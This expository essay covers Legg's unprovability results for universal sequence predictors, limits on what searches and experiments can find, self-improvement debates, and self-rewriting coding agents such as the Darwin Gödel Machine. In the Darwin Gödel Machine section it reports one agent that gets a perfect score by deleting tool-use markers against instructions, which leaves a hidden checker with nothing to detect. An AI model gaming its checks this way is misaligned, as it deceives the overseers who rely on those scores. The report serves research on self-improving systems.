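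Kosoy's 2026 work fits that description fairly well. She looks for measures of complexity for which a predictor makes few mistakes and runs fast. Her main example takes its measure from LZ77, a compression method that cuts the data into pieces. Each piece is either a new symbol or the longest stretch that has occurred earlier. The complexity of the data is the number of pieces, m. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv proposed this count in 1976 as a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, but Kosoy knows of no earlier work that used LZ77 for prediction.

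Her predictor finds all earlier occurrences of the current piece and predicts the symbol that followed most of them. After 01001010, for example, the current piece is 10, which has occurred twice before, followed once by 0 and once by 1, so the count is tied. If the next symbol is 0, only the occurrence followed by 0 still counts. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining occurrences, so over n symbols the predictor makes at most 1 + log₂ n mistakes per piece, or m(1 + log₂ n) in all.

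The example is the start of the Fibonacci word, built by starting with 0 and 01 and repeatedly joining the last two strings. It never settles into a repeating block, so no fixed number of past symbols determines the next one. Its first million symbols form only about 30 pieces, so the predictor makes at most roughly 600 mistakes. For comparison, Kosoy cites a 1992 result for a predictor based on a related compression method, LZ78. It bounds only the extra mistakes compared with the best predictor that uses a fixed number of past symbols, and the bound grows like n/√(log n), almost as fast as the length of the data, n.

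Kosoy's predictor also needs little memory, because it stores the pieces rather than the data. Its total running time on such highly repetitive sequences is nearly proportional to their length. She also considers another measure, the size of the smallest finite-state machine that computes a symbol from the digits of its position. Two states are enough for the Thue–Morse sequence 01101001…, whose symbol at position i (counting from 0) is 1 if i has an odd number of 1s in binary. The machine in her first paper reads the digits from left to right, and *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) extends the approach to machines that read from right to left.

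All of these guarantees have ordinary proofs, for complexities of any size, but they cover much narrower classes of sequences than Legg's. For example, a short program can write the binary digits of π, but as far as anyone can tell, the digits contain no more repetition than coin tosses. LZ77 therefore splits them into so many pieces that the limit on mistakes is no lower than the number of symbols.

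## From "no proof" to "only by experiment"

Legg's unprovability theorem is about proofs, whereas the conclusion of his first report is about how people will have to develop AI. Getting from one to the other takes five premises:

1. Intelligence depends on prediction.
2. A generally intelligent system has to learn every sequence in C_n for some large n.
3. For large n, F contains no proof that any particular program does this.
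4. People can find an algorithm by mathematics only if they can prove that it has the property they want.
5. What people cannot find by mathematics, they have to find by experiment.

Legg proved only the premise about F. The requirement to predict every sequence in C_n is doubtful, because the sequences that cause the difficulty are practically impossible to compute. Legg uses only the phrase "in other words" to get from the claim that nobody can prove "p is in P_n" to the claim that nobody can find p.

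### From predictors to agents

An agent chooses actions that affect what happens next. In reinforcement learning, it also receives rewards, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg argues that an agent cannot know for certain which actions will lead to reward later, so it has to predict this. He concludes that his results also apply to agents, so very powerful agents must be complex, and nobody can discover extremely powerful ones mathematically.

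The need for prediction isn't enough to establish this. If one button always gives more reward than the others, an agent can do perfectly well by pressing it forever. But a wide enough range of environments includes guessing games, which make the extension exact. In each round, the agent presses 0 or 1, sees the next symbol of a sequence ω, and earns a point if the two match.

Suppose an agent loses only finitely many rounds of this game for every ω in C_n. A short piece of code can turn the agent into a predictor, which takes the symbols so far, replays the game from the beginning and outputs the agent's next press. This predictor is in P_n, so its complexity is more than n − 100 bits with the illustrative figures. If the added code also takes 100 bits, the agent's complexity is more than n − 200 bits. If F could prove that the agent succeeds in all these games, it could also prove that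 the predictor is in P_n, which is impossible above the threshold.

However, failing one of these games barely lowers an agent's score on Legg's own measure of intelligence. The measure, which he developed with Hutter, adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives an environment of complexity k a weight of 2^−k. An agent that fails completely in a game of complexity 1,000 loses at most 2^−1,000 from a score that can reach 1.

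### The argument from length alone

Legg also argues for experiment because highly complex theories are hard to work with. This argument relies on the length bound, not on incompleteness. A theory that tells people how to compute predictions is in effect a prediction algorithm, so a very general theory must be very long. Legg and colleagues repeated this argument in 2008, just before stating the unprovability theorem.

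The weak point is the link between length and difficulty. Kolmogorov complexity is only the length of a program, but as the blog post *Complexity and Intelligence* warns, the word "complexity" also suggests "a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears inside". Legg's predictor for C_1,000 contains a count, about 1,000 bits long, that nobody knows, but it otherwise works in three steps, and a one-paragraph proof shows that it succeeds with the right count. A short program can be much harder to analyze. PA cannot prove, for instance, that the short program based on Goodstein's function writes forever.

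If the threshold is about 1,000 bits, programs just above it are short enough to study. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about the length of a sentence. Even the 215-state machine for set theory, whose table takes 4,300 bits, has a computer-checked proof.

The argument is stronger for programs of billions of bits whose parts all affect one another. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports a similar position from Nivel and Thórisson, who hold that programs that write their own code must proceed by experiment rather than by proofs of correctness, because only experiment is tractable. Arguments of this kind concern how hard a proof is to find, not whether one exists, so better tools for analysis can weaken them.

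### Finding an algorithm without a proof

The unprovability theorem limits what people can prove about an algorithm, but they can still write the algorithm down. For example, ZFC cannot prove that the proof-list predictor for ZFC always answers, but people found the predictor anyway. Legg describes a similar case in his thesis. Hutter used statistical principles to derive a rule for setting a learning rate, and Legg checked the derivation and tested the rule successfully before anyone had proved that it converges.

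In the same way, someone could write down a member of P_10,000 without being able to prove that it is one. They could use Legg's construction with a count that they had guessed or based on an unproved conjecture. The guess would almost certainly be wrong, but not because a proof is missing.

Some systems do require a proof before they act. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes Schmidhuber acknowledging the drawback that, even with unlimited computing power, the machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". A Gödel machine therefore can't adopt a program for being in P_n unless it can prove that the program is in P_n.

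Such a machine faces a related difficulty when it considers a successor that will reason from the same axioms. To trust the successor's conclusions in general, the machine would have to prove that everything those axioms imply is true. Löb's theorem implies that a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own soundness, so Yampolskiy lists this difficulty among the obstacles to self-improvement.

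*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* describes an architecture that builds a stronger system each time it reaches an undecidable statement, then reaches a new undecidable statement in the stronger system. If a program determines the whole series of systems, the unprovability theorem also applies to the series.

Human mathematicians don't work under the Gödel machine's rule, so if they cannot find members of P_n for large n, the reason must be something other than the lack of a proof. The length bound is one such reason, but it applies to experiments as well.

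### Searches that run trials

Suppose that a search program of s bits receives no data while it runs, and that it eventually prints a program p. Adding an instruction to run p turns the search into a program that makes all of p's guesses. If this instruction takes 100 bits, then K(p) ≤ s + 100. If p is in P_n, the length bound gives K(p) > n − 100. Both can be true only if

n < s + 200.

So a search program of a million bits cannot print a member of P_n for any n of 1,000,200 or more.

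The derivation doesn't depend on how the search works. Suppose two search programs of a million bits each are looking for a member of P_2,000,000. One goes through the proofs of ZFC and never finds a proof that some predictor belongs to this set. The other generates a billion candidate predictors, tests each on a trillion symbols of simulated data, keeps the best, changes them slightly, and repeats this for a million years before it prints the winner. That predictor has passed every test, but it is not in P_2,000,000, because the search program that prints it describes it in little more than a million bits.

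A search program can print a member of P_n that its author stored in it, so the limit is on what the search itself can add.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong have quoted the abstract of Legg's first report when debating whether an AI system could become much more intelligent by thinking alone. Some argued that it would have to experiment on the world. Others replied that a virtual world would be enough, which would make the task essentially mathematical. A virtual world does not help find members of P_n, because it is itself a program. Its length is already part of s, and everything that happens in it is a computation that the search could have carried out.

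### Searches that toss coins

A search can use coin tosses to get any number of bits that are not in its program. If it guesses the count h for n = 10,000 by tossing a coin for each bit, it will be right with probability about 2^−10,001. The derivation above doesn't rule out a cleverer search with much better odds, because a predictor that depends on the tosses may be far more complex than the search program.

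However, we can eliminate the coin tosses by taking a vote among all their possible outcomes. Suppose a search program of s bits prints a member of P_n with a probability of 80%. Given some data, a program without coin tosses proceeds as follows.

1. Run the search side by side for all possible series of tosses. A run that stops after j tosses has a weight of 2^−j, which is its probability.
2. Whenever a run prints a program, start that program on the data.
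3. Wait until programs with a total weight of more than 75% have made a guess.
4. Output the guess that has more weight behind it.

The waiting always ends, because runs with a total weight of 80% print members of P_n, which always give a prediction. The vote is therefore a predictor. It is also in P_n, because on any sequence in C_n it eventually stops making mistakes, as follows. Each member of P_n eventually stops making mistakes on the sequence, so as the data grow, the total weight of the members that will still make one falls towards zero. Once it is below 5%, wrong guesses can come only from these members and from the 20% of runs that failed, so less than 25% of the weight votes for a wrong guess. Since more than 75% has voted, more than 50% votes for the right one, and the vote makes no mistakes from then on.

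If the instructions for the vote take 300 bits, its complexity is at most s + 300. By the length bound, that complexity is more than n − 100, so n < s + 400. The same reasoning applies to any search that finds a member of P_n with probability above 75%, so such a search has almost the same limit as one that uses no coin flips.

A more elaborate vote handles searches that succeed less often. If the search succeeds with probability 2^−d, the voting program has to reduce a program's weight after each mistake and store about d more bits, which record how much of the weight belongs to programs that answer on every input. It takes about s + d bits, so n cannot be much larger than s + d. A search program of 5,000 bits therefore prints a member of P_10,000 with probability at most about 2^−5,000, which is the chance of guessing the 5,000 missing bits.

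### Information from outside

Real experiments, unlike simulated ones, bring in outside data. If a search reads b bits of it, those bits count as an addition to its program, so the length bound only requires n to be less than about s + b. With enough data, the bound no longer rules out success. For example, a search that somehow received the count h for n = 10,000 could print Legg's predictor immediately.

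But most data would not help. Suppose the data come from a partly random source whose probabilities a t-bit program can compute, as when thermometer readings follow a short law plus noise. A program that tosses coins can then imitate the source. Together, the search and this program form a coin-tossing search of about s + t bits, so by the voting argument they cannot reliably produce a member of P_n for n much above s + t. This holds even if the search uses a trillion readings.

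Levin asks whether any other kind of source could do better. A task that no program can carry out may still be easy. For example, no program can print strings of every length that resist compression to half their length, but a set of dice produces them almost every time. In Levin's geometrical example, some sets of square tiles with colored edges can cover the plane with matching colors, but only in patterns that no program can compute. Dice can produce a pattern for some of these sets but not for others. An algorithm may therefore fail where chance succeeds, as long as many different answers are right. P_n also has infinitely many members, so showing that algorithms fail would not have been enough to show that chance fails too.

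Levin uses mutual information to study such questions. According to *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019), the number of bits that a computable sequence shares with any other sequence is at most the complexity of the program that computes it, up to a constant. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* puts the probability that random processing increases mutual information by d bits on the order of 2^−d.

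Levin obtains a limit much like the one from the vote for his own problem, which is to answer all n-bit questions of a universal kind. A randomized algorithm succeeds with probability about 2^−n, apart from a factor that grows far more slowly than 2^n.

All of this is mathematics about programs and coin flips. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) separates this mathematics from the philosophical part of Levin's argument, his independence postulate, which extends the impossibility to "any physical means whatsoever". Under the postulate, anything easy to locate shares little information with a sequence that has a short definition.

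Levin calls his case for the postulate inductive. Scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, which are deterministic or random, and neither kind can be expected to increase the information about a given mathematical sequence. Quantum theory works somewhat differently from ordinary probability, but Levin finds it hard to believe that any realistic new kind of process would increase this information. A physical source of unlimited information about a mathematical sequence would therefore have to rest on an elementary process that nobody could explain any further, which he grants one cannot rule out. He compares his postulate to the principle that no engine can draw power from uniform heat, which is also unprovable but has proven arguments behind it.

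The postulate covers every member of P_n, not just Legg's predictor with its count h. Computation and chance together produce a member of P_n with a probability of only about 2^−n. Someone who knew which statements of arithmetic are true could tell members from other programs, and so could describe any member in about n fewer bits. Each member therefore shares about n bits of information with the sequence of arithmetical truths, which has a short definition. A few hundred bits are probably enough to specify one file on one computer at a given time. If Levin is right, no file that can be specified so briefly contains a member of P_10,000, whatever experiments went into producing it.

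So if the postulate is true, experimenters also cannot find the predictors that Legg said could not be found mathematically. If it is false, some physical source might supply the count h, but experimenters would have no way to confirm that the number they read was correct.

Outside information about other things is plentiful. Levin jokes that nobody need worry that mathematical publications contain little information about the truths of arithmetic, since those truths contain little information about the stock market. Predicting share prices requires past prices and company reports. Legg's thesis discusses another source, the brain. To build a working simulation of it, people would have to copy its basic units and their connections faithfully, but would not need to understand how the whole produces intelligence.

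*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the designers of predictors. Let q be all the information the designers already have, and compare their predictor with a version of Solomonoff's method that can also consult q. To do substantially better on some data, their predictor must contain information about the data that is not in q. If a program can simulate the designers' thinking as a physical process, then any method open to them amounts to a little new code, the information in q, and chance. New code adds at most one bit of the missing information for each bit of its length, and such a method very probably yields a predictor that is not much better than Solomonoff's method with q.

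The universal predictor in this comparison ignores computing time, and no computer can run it. Designers can still contribute a great deal by finding predictors that use the information in q quickly. They may find these by proof, trial or both.

### What trials are evidence for

No finite test can show that a predictor is in P_n. Suppose a test uses the first million symbols of a thousand sequences. A predictor that stores the whole test in a table gets every symbol right. If it guesses 0 on all other data, it never learns 111…, so it is not in P_n once n is large enough for C_n to include that sequence.

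A bad result proves equally little. If we change a predictor in P_n so that it guesses wrong on all the test data, it still makes only finitely many mistakes on each sequence, so it remains in P_n. Guesses on a finite amount of data therefore can't show whether a predictor is in P_n.

Yampolskiy raises a different problem about testing, based on Rice's theorem. No single procedure can tell, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. Proofs about many individual programs are still possible, including most that programmers write on purpose. Legg's theorem is more restrictive, because above the threshold F cannot certify any program.

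*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence, which it defines relative to a range of tasks, a probability distribution over them and a budget of resources. The paper argues that an agent with such a budget cannot in general determine whether it or a modified successor satisfies the definition. The agent can measure its progress on the tasks it has seen, but the definition also covers tasks it has not seen.

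But experimenters in AI rarely aim at anything like P_n. They usually want a system that does well on the tasks at hand, and trials are good evidence of whether it does. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 tasks at random from those that a system will face, and the system solves 93% of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, implies that the probability that the success rate in such a test differs from the true rate by more than two percentage points is less than 1 in 1,000.

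The developer can also use the same test to choose among many systems. If the developer tests a million systems, all built before anyone drew the tasks, the probability that even one result is off by more than four points is less than one in ten million. A system that had memorized an older test would do badly on the new tasks, so the developer would notice.

This guarantee covers only average performance, while a predictor in P_n must succeed on every sequence in C_n. The guarantee also no longer applies if the system later faces a different kind of task. Yampolskiy points out that improvement in one area often comes with losses in another, and asks how to compare a system that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. We can settle this by testing only after we decide how much each game counts.

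The 93% figure comes from the trial, and a theorem shows how far anyone can rely on it. The developer doesn't need a theorem about how the system works inside.

### Arguments about self-improvement

People use this kind of reasoning most in debates about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better system, which designs a better one still. A program can learn to predict sequences far more complex than itself, as the repeating-block predictor does. People often misread Legg as having proved that this is impossible.

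In September 2008 Matt Mahoney announced a formal model of self-improvement on the SL4 mailing list. In the version Yampolskiy describes, each program in an endless series writes the next one, which does better at a fixed goal. Mahoney showed that the complexity of the k-th program grows no faster than log k, because the first program and the number k are enough to reproduce it. After a billion generations, k adds only about 30 bits, or about 60 with a marker for where it ends. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

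This conclusion is right for membership in P_n. A self-improving program that starts with a million bits and receives no data will not reach P_n for n much above a million. For most other purposes, complexity is a poor measure of what a system gains. Yampolskiy also offers a proof that a program can never change itself to solve a problem it could not solve before, because the change would have been part of how it solved the problem. The proof treats what a program would eventually do as something it can already do.

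The LessWrong post *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* answers a Twitter user, @atroyn, who had argued from Kolmogorov complexity that recursive self-improvement is impossible. Its main argument is that a better predictor need not be more complex, because a program that reasons badly in many peculiar ways can be very long, while a description of ideal reasoning is short. This is a fair reply for ordinary performance, but no computer can run Solomonoff's ideal method, and every computable predictor that learns all of C_n has to be long. A commenter makes this last point, linking to Legg's paper, and adds that real programs can improve by finding faster programs that provably draw the same inferences.

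Another commenter illustrates the importance of speed with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself. The source code that produces AlphaZero after one practice game differs from the code that produces it after 10^20 games by only the few characters that specify the number of games. The two versions therefore have almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, but only the second can play well without further practice.

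That commenter also defends part of @atroyn's argument. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, an AI system cannot learn how it landed by building a more intelligent successor, because someone has to look at the coin. But the commenter says an existing system has many other ways to improve, such as drawing more conclusions from what it knows, reading data it has not yet examined, or running many copies of itself at once.

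*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also draws on Levin's theory, and argues that self-improvement is not near without what it calls symbolic model synthesis. That is a claim about which methods people should use, but the limits on P_n don't favor any method, because they apply equally to every search that starts with the same information.

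## How learning algorithms have been found in practice

The limits on P_n apply to both trials and proofs, so they don't settle which finds more useful algorithms. Legg argued that incompleteness forces people to experiment. His colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber had drawn the opposite lesson from Gödel and designed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the change helps. Researchers have since replaced its proofs with tests, and have also found new learning rules by automated search and by derivation.

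### A machine that waits for a proof

A Gödel machine starts with two programs, an ordinary problem solver that acts in the world and a proof searcher. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the resources each operation uses, what is known about the environment, and the goal. It looks for new code and a proof that switching to that code now gives a higher expected reward than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine switches, even if the new code replaces the proof searcher.

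The machine could keep its current code and search for a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that waiting isn't worthwhile. Suppose one rewrite would double the machine's speed, and another hour of searching would find one that would triple it. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that switching immediately is worth more than searching for another hour. Any rewrite it makes is therefore the best available choice according to its axioms.

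In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber was not troubled that the machine has to ignore improvements it cannot prove, because where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". This premise is stronger than the one Legg's argument needs, since it covers everything people might do, including experiments. The journal version, *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), lists "AI becoming a formal science" among its keywords.

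Nobody turned the Gödel machine into a useful system. Legg listed it in 2008 among several theoretical routes to AI, none of which had come close to achieving the power of models like AIXI in practice. One obstacle is the time needed to find a proof, which grows exponentially with the proof's length if the searcher goes through all proofs in order of length. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries out short programs that generate proofs. This can reach some long proofs much sooner, but a large constant slowdown may remain. Schmidhuber put that slowdown at far more than 10^1000 for Hutter's related proof-searching algorithms. He hoped that a Gödel machine would find a faster searcher through its own proofs.

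Stating the axioms is a more basic obstacle. For a program that repairs software, they would have to describe the faults it will meet and how its parts will respond to them, and nobody can write that down. This problem is separate from incompleteness, because nobody can begin a proof without a precise statement of what to prove.

### Replacing the proof with a test

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the self-rewriting and gave up the proof. Their system starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text) and some Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes. The system rewrites the code around it as follows:

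1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances, and having many children lowers them.
2. Let the parent read the logs of its own test runs, propose a new feature, and write it into a copy of its own code.
3. Test the copy on programming tasks.
4. Add the copy to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Over eighty rounds on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, the share of bugs that the best agent fixed rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains are too large to be luck. Zhang and colleagues tested the strongest agents on 200 SWE-bench tasks, where chance typically moves a score of 50% by about 3.5 points.

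The new features were practical. For example, the first agent could only overwrite a whole file, whereas later ones could replace a single passage. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best. The features still helped when the agent ran on other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of the version used during the search, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

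The archive also mattered. Two of the agents on the path to the best one scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only higher scores would have discarded both. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always modified the latest agent, a single bad change made further progress harder. Progress soon tapered off when they kept the archive but had the original agent make all the changes.

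"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" explains that without restrictive assumptions, proving that a change to an AI system will help is impossible in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help one language model and confuse another. However, if the model's random choices are fixed, running two agents on 200 tasks is a finite computation, and a record of it amounts to a proof that one agent solves more of these tasks than the other. The record doesn't prove that the same agent will do better on other tasks.

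In a separate run of the same system, an agent gamed the test used to score it. With very long inputs, the language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its results instead of using the tool. Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. Their code inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and a checking function looked for the same markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate an imitation. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Another got a perfect score after only two modifications by removing the markers, against instructions, which left the checking function with nothing to detect. The researchers had hidden this function from the agents, and agents gamed the score more often when it was visible.

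A Gödel machine with the same scoring function as its goal could make the same change with a valid proof. A proof shows that a change serves the stated goal, so it does not protect against a badly stated goal.

### From Darwin to Mendel

Gödel Agent (2025) came before the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys 31 works on self-improving agents and the code around their models, credits Gödel Agent with first applying Schmidhuber's idea to language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

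Schmidhuber co-authored one of the successors, *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which examined how well an agent's test score predicts how good its descendants will be. The score predicted this rather poorly. In runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation between an agent's score and the best score among its descendants was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relation, and 0 is none.) Wang and colleagues therefore judge an agent by pooling its results with those of all its descendants, which gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.63.

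In a comparison on 60 SWE-bench tasks, their machine improved from 40% to 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks. The saving in computation is clearer, with their machine using 517 processor hours against 1,231. On the full test set of 500 tasks, a longer run raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%.

Wang and colleagues also prove that anyone who knew exactly how well each agent's descendants would eventually do could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent counts, that every test can be repeated under the same conditions, and that the Gödel machine finds its proofs without using any resources. The real system has only estimates from tests, and the theorem doesn't establish how accurate these must be. It gave the designers a quantity to aim for, but it doesn't guarantee that any change the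 machine makes is an improvement.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed the evidence used to choose each edit to an agent's code. Earlier systems usually showed an agent one failed attempt at one task. Theirs may instead show it two attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. Suppose two failed tasks each depend on five parts of the agent's code, and two of those parts are shared. If both failures have the same cause, the fault must lie in one of the shared parts. Liu and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely. But the proof assumes that the comparisons are sound, and their simulations assume an advantage in repair rates. The evidence that real agents benefit comes from benchmarks. With an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on Polyglot rose from 50.8% to 93.3%.

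Each of these systems still contains a procedure that people wrote and that the system can't change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a fixed step turns test results into an instruction for the next edit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this step editable too, so that the system could also be used for tasks other than coding. On one of these, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, its accuracy rose from 0 to 71%. The starting score is misleading because the first agent didn't give its answers in the required format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, and the difference between 59% and 71% was not statistically significant.

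Moving the evolved editing procedure to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, gave better evidence of general improvement. In 50 rounds it produced a grader with 63% accuracy, while the original procedure typically produced none that worked. When both procedures could keep improving themselves for 200 rounds, the evolved one produced a grader with 64% accuracy and the original one with 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. People still chose the tasks, the tests and the rule for picking parents.

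| System | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | SWE-bench, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026) | SWE-bench, 500 tasks | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The language models differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. The first agent in the last row already scored higher than the best Polyglot agents of the other systems, mainly because it used a newer model.

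That model also supplies most of the outside information. Its billions of parameters reflect a large amount of human-written text and code. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the proof-based and test-based machines in a single framework, in which the agents, the archive and the editing rules are the changing state of one computation. One fixed program with the same model, code repositories and feedback could simulate everything such a machine does, so self-rewriting doesn't get around the limit on searches.

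### Searching for learning rules

The self-rewriting agents do not change the learning algorithm, because the model's parameters stay fixed. Other searches have targeted the rule that adjusts the parameters.

AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project, began with empty programs. Each program had three parts, one to set up its memory, one to predict and one to learn. The search filled these in by making random changes using basic mathematical operations. It tested the programs on telling apart two kinds of small photographs, then kept and modified the better ones. It rediscovered small neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method of working out how each parameter affects the error.

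A related search produced the optimizer Lion in 2023. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters based on gradients, which measure how the error would respond to a small change in each parameter. The search started from AdamW, a widely used optimizer designed by people. Lion keeps a running average of past gradients, mixes it with the current one, and uses only the sign of the result. Every parameter therefore moves by the same amount, up or down, apart from a separate pull towards zero. The researchers arrived at this rule by removing redundant instructions from the evolved program and simplifying it by hand. A theory followed within the year, when others worked out mathematically that the rule minimizes the error while keeping every parameter within a fixed range.

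DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025, searches for reinforcement learning rules. In most reinforcement learning methods, people specify what an agent should predict and how it should correct its predictions. In DiscoRL, a second neural network supplies the corrections. Many agents use these corrections to learn Atari games, and the system adjusts the second network in the direction that would have earned the agents more reward. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed rules on these games and also worked on games that were not used in the search.

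AlphaEvolve, another 2025 system from Google DeepMind, has language models propose changes to a program and a separate evaluator score the results. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best general method, known since 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve found the method by trial and error, but anyone can prove it correct by expanding the algebra. It also sped up a piece of code used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about 1%.

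People supplied a good deal in every case.

| Search | Starting point | Source of feedback | What people designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | empty programs | labeled photographs | the operations and the three-part form |
| Lion | the AdamW optimizer | small networks in training | the building blocks and the final simplification |
| DiscoRL | an untrained network | rewards in games | the agents and the kinds of things they predict |
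| AlphaEvolve | a user's working program | a user's scoring code | the goal, the scoring code and the language models' training |

The amount of outside data can be surprisingly small. Most Atari cartridges held only a few kilobytes, so the 57 games used to discover DiscoRL's first rule add up to a few hundred kilobytes of program. The search found which of many possible rules works well on such games, and that knowledge came mostly from computation. Like AlphaZero's practice games, it adds little Kolmogorov complexity but took a great deal of computing to produce.

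Language models now write such searches as well as take part in them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), for example, is about evolving a learnable optimizer "from zero". It places its approach in the line of work from the Gödel machine to the systems that replaced proofs with tests.

### A derived rule, and the tests it still needed

Hutter's learning-rate rule, which Legg tested in his thesis, is an example of the opposite approach. It applies to temporal-difference learning, a method of estimating how much reward to expect from each state of an environment. Future rewards count for less the further away they are, by a factor γ per step. When the learner moves from state s to state s′ and receives the reward r, it corrects its estimate V(s) as follows:

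V(s) ← V(s) + α (r + γV(s′) − V(s)).

If V(s) is 2, V(s′) is 3, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9, the new estimate of V(s) based on this step is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With α = 0.1, V(s) moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 3.7, which makes it 2.17. A refinement called TD(λ) also corrects the values of recently visited states, using a trace E(s) that fades with time.

The estimates never settle if the learning rate, α, is too high, and learning takes too long if it is too low. Users find a good value by trying several. Such tuning is still a burden. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* says that moving a reinforcement-learning algorithm from video games to robots, for instance, takes substantial effort, expertise and computation.

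Hutter's derivation removes α in four steps.

1. Define the error to be minimized. For each past step k, take the difference between the estimate for the state at that step and v_k, the total discounted reward from then on. Square these differences and add them up, with less weight on old ones if the environment may change.
2. Set the derivative to zero. The best estimate for a state turns out to be the average of v_k over all visits to it.
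3. Deal with the future. Part of each v_k consists of rewards that haven't arrived yet, so replace that part with the current estimate for the present state.
4. Solve the resulting equations, and rewrite the solution as a correction to be made after each step.

The outcome is the TD(λ) rule again, except that in place of α there is now

β = [1 / (N(s′) − γE(s′))] × [N(s′) / N(s)],

where N(s) counts the visits to s. If the learner hasn't been in s′ recently, E(s′) is close to zero and β is close to 1/N(s). On the tenth visit to s, the estimate then moves a tenth of the way to the new value, as in an ordinary running average. Legg admitted that he had no clear intuition for the first factor. The algebra suggests one. Rewards counted from an earlier visit to s′ include the rewards still to come from the present visit, so the estimate for s′ appears on both sides of its own equation, and solving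 for it produces this factor.

The derivation guarantees very little about how the rule performs. Legg had picked it as the most promising of several in Hutter's handwritten notes and had to test experimentally whether it worked well. His first test was a chain of 21 states, in which the learner moves left or right at random and receives a reward of 1 at one end and −1 at the other. TD(λ) with a high learning rate learned quickly at first but became unstable. With a lower rate, it reached its smallest error after about 4,000 steps and then got worse. The new rule learned quickly and stayed accurate.

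On a chain of 51 states, no fixed learning rate performed nearly as well as the new rule. Rates that shrink over time did better, but Legg found none that beat the rule. He then built it into Sarsa(λ), a standard method for choosing actions, and tested the result on a grid of 70 squares with a wind that pushes the learner off course. The modified version learned slightly more slowly than ordinary Sarsa(λ) at first but performed clearly better by the end. Each step took about 1.7 times as long to compute.

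In tests where the rewards changed every 5,000 steps, the rule did poorly in the second half of the first period. The derivation doesn't explain this result, and Legg wrote that he wasn't sure why it happened. The derivation also applies only to environments with few enough states to list in a table.

Legg and Hutter set out to scale down AIXI but ended up improving an existing algorithm that hardly resembles it. The example supports the milder of Legg's two arguments, that theory becomes hard to work with. It has no bearing on unprovability, because everything in it is far too simple for unprovability to arise.

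### Muon

Theory played a larger part in the design of the optimizer Muon, which Keller Jordan and others introduced in 2024. Many of a neural network's parameters form matrices, and so do their gradients. A gradient matrix combines changes in several independent directions, often of very different strengths, such as 10, 1 and 0.1. An ordinary gradient step moves almost entirely in the strongest direction. Muon takes a running average of the gradients and makes its strengths roughly equal, so the step moves about as far in the weaker directions as in the strongest.

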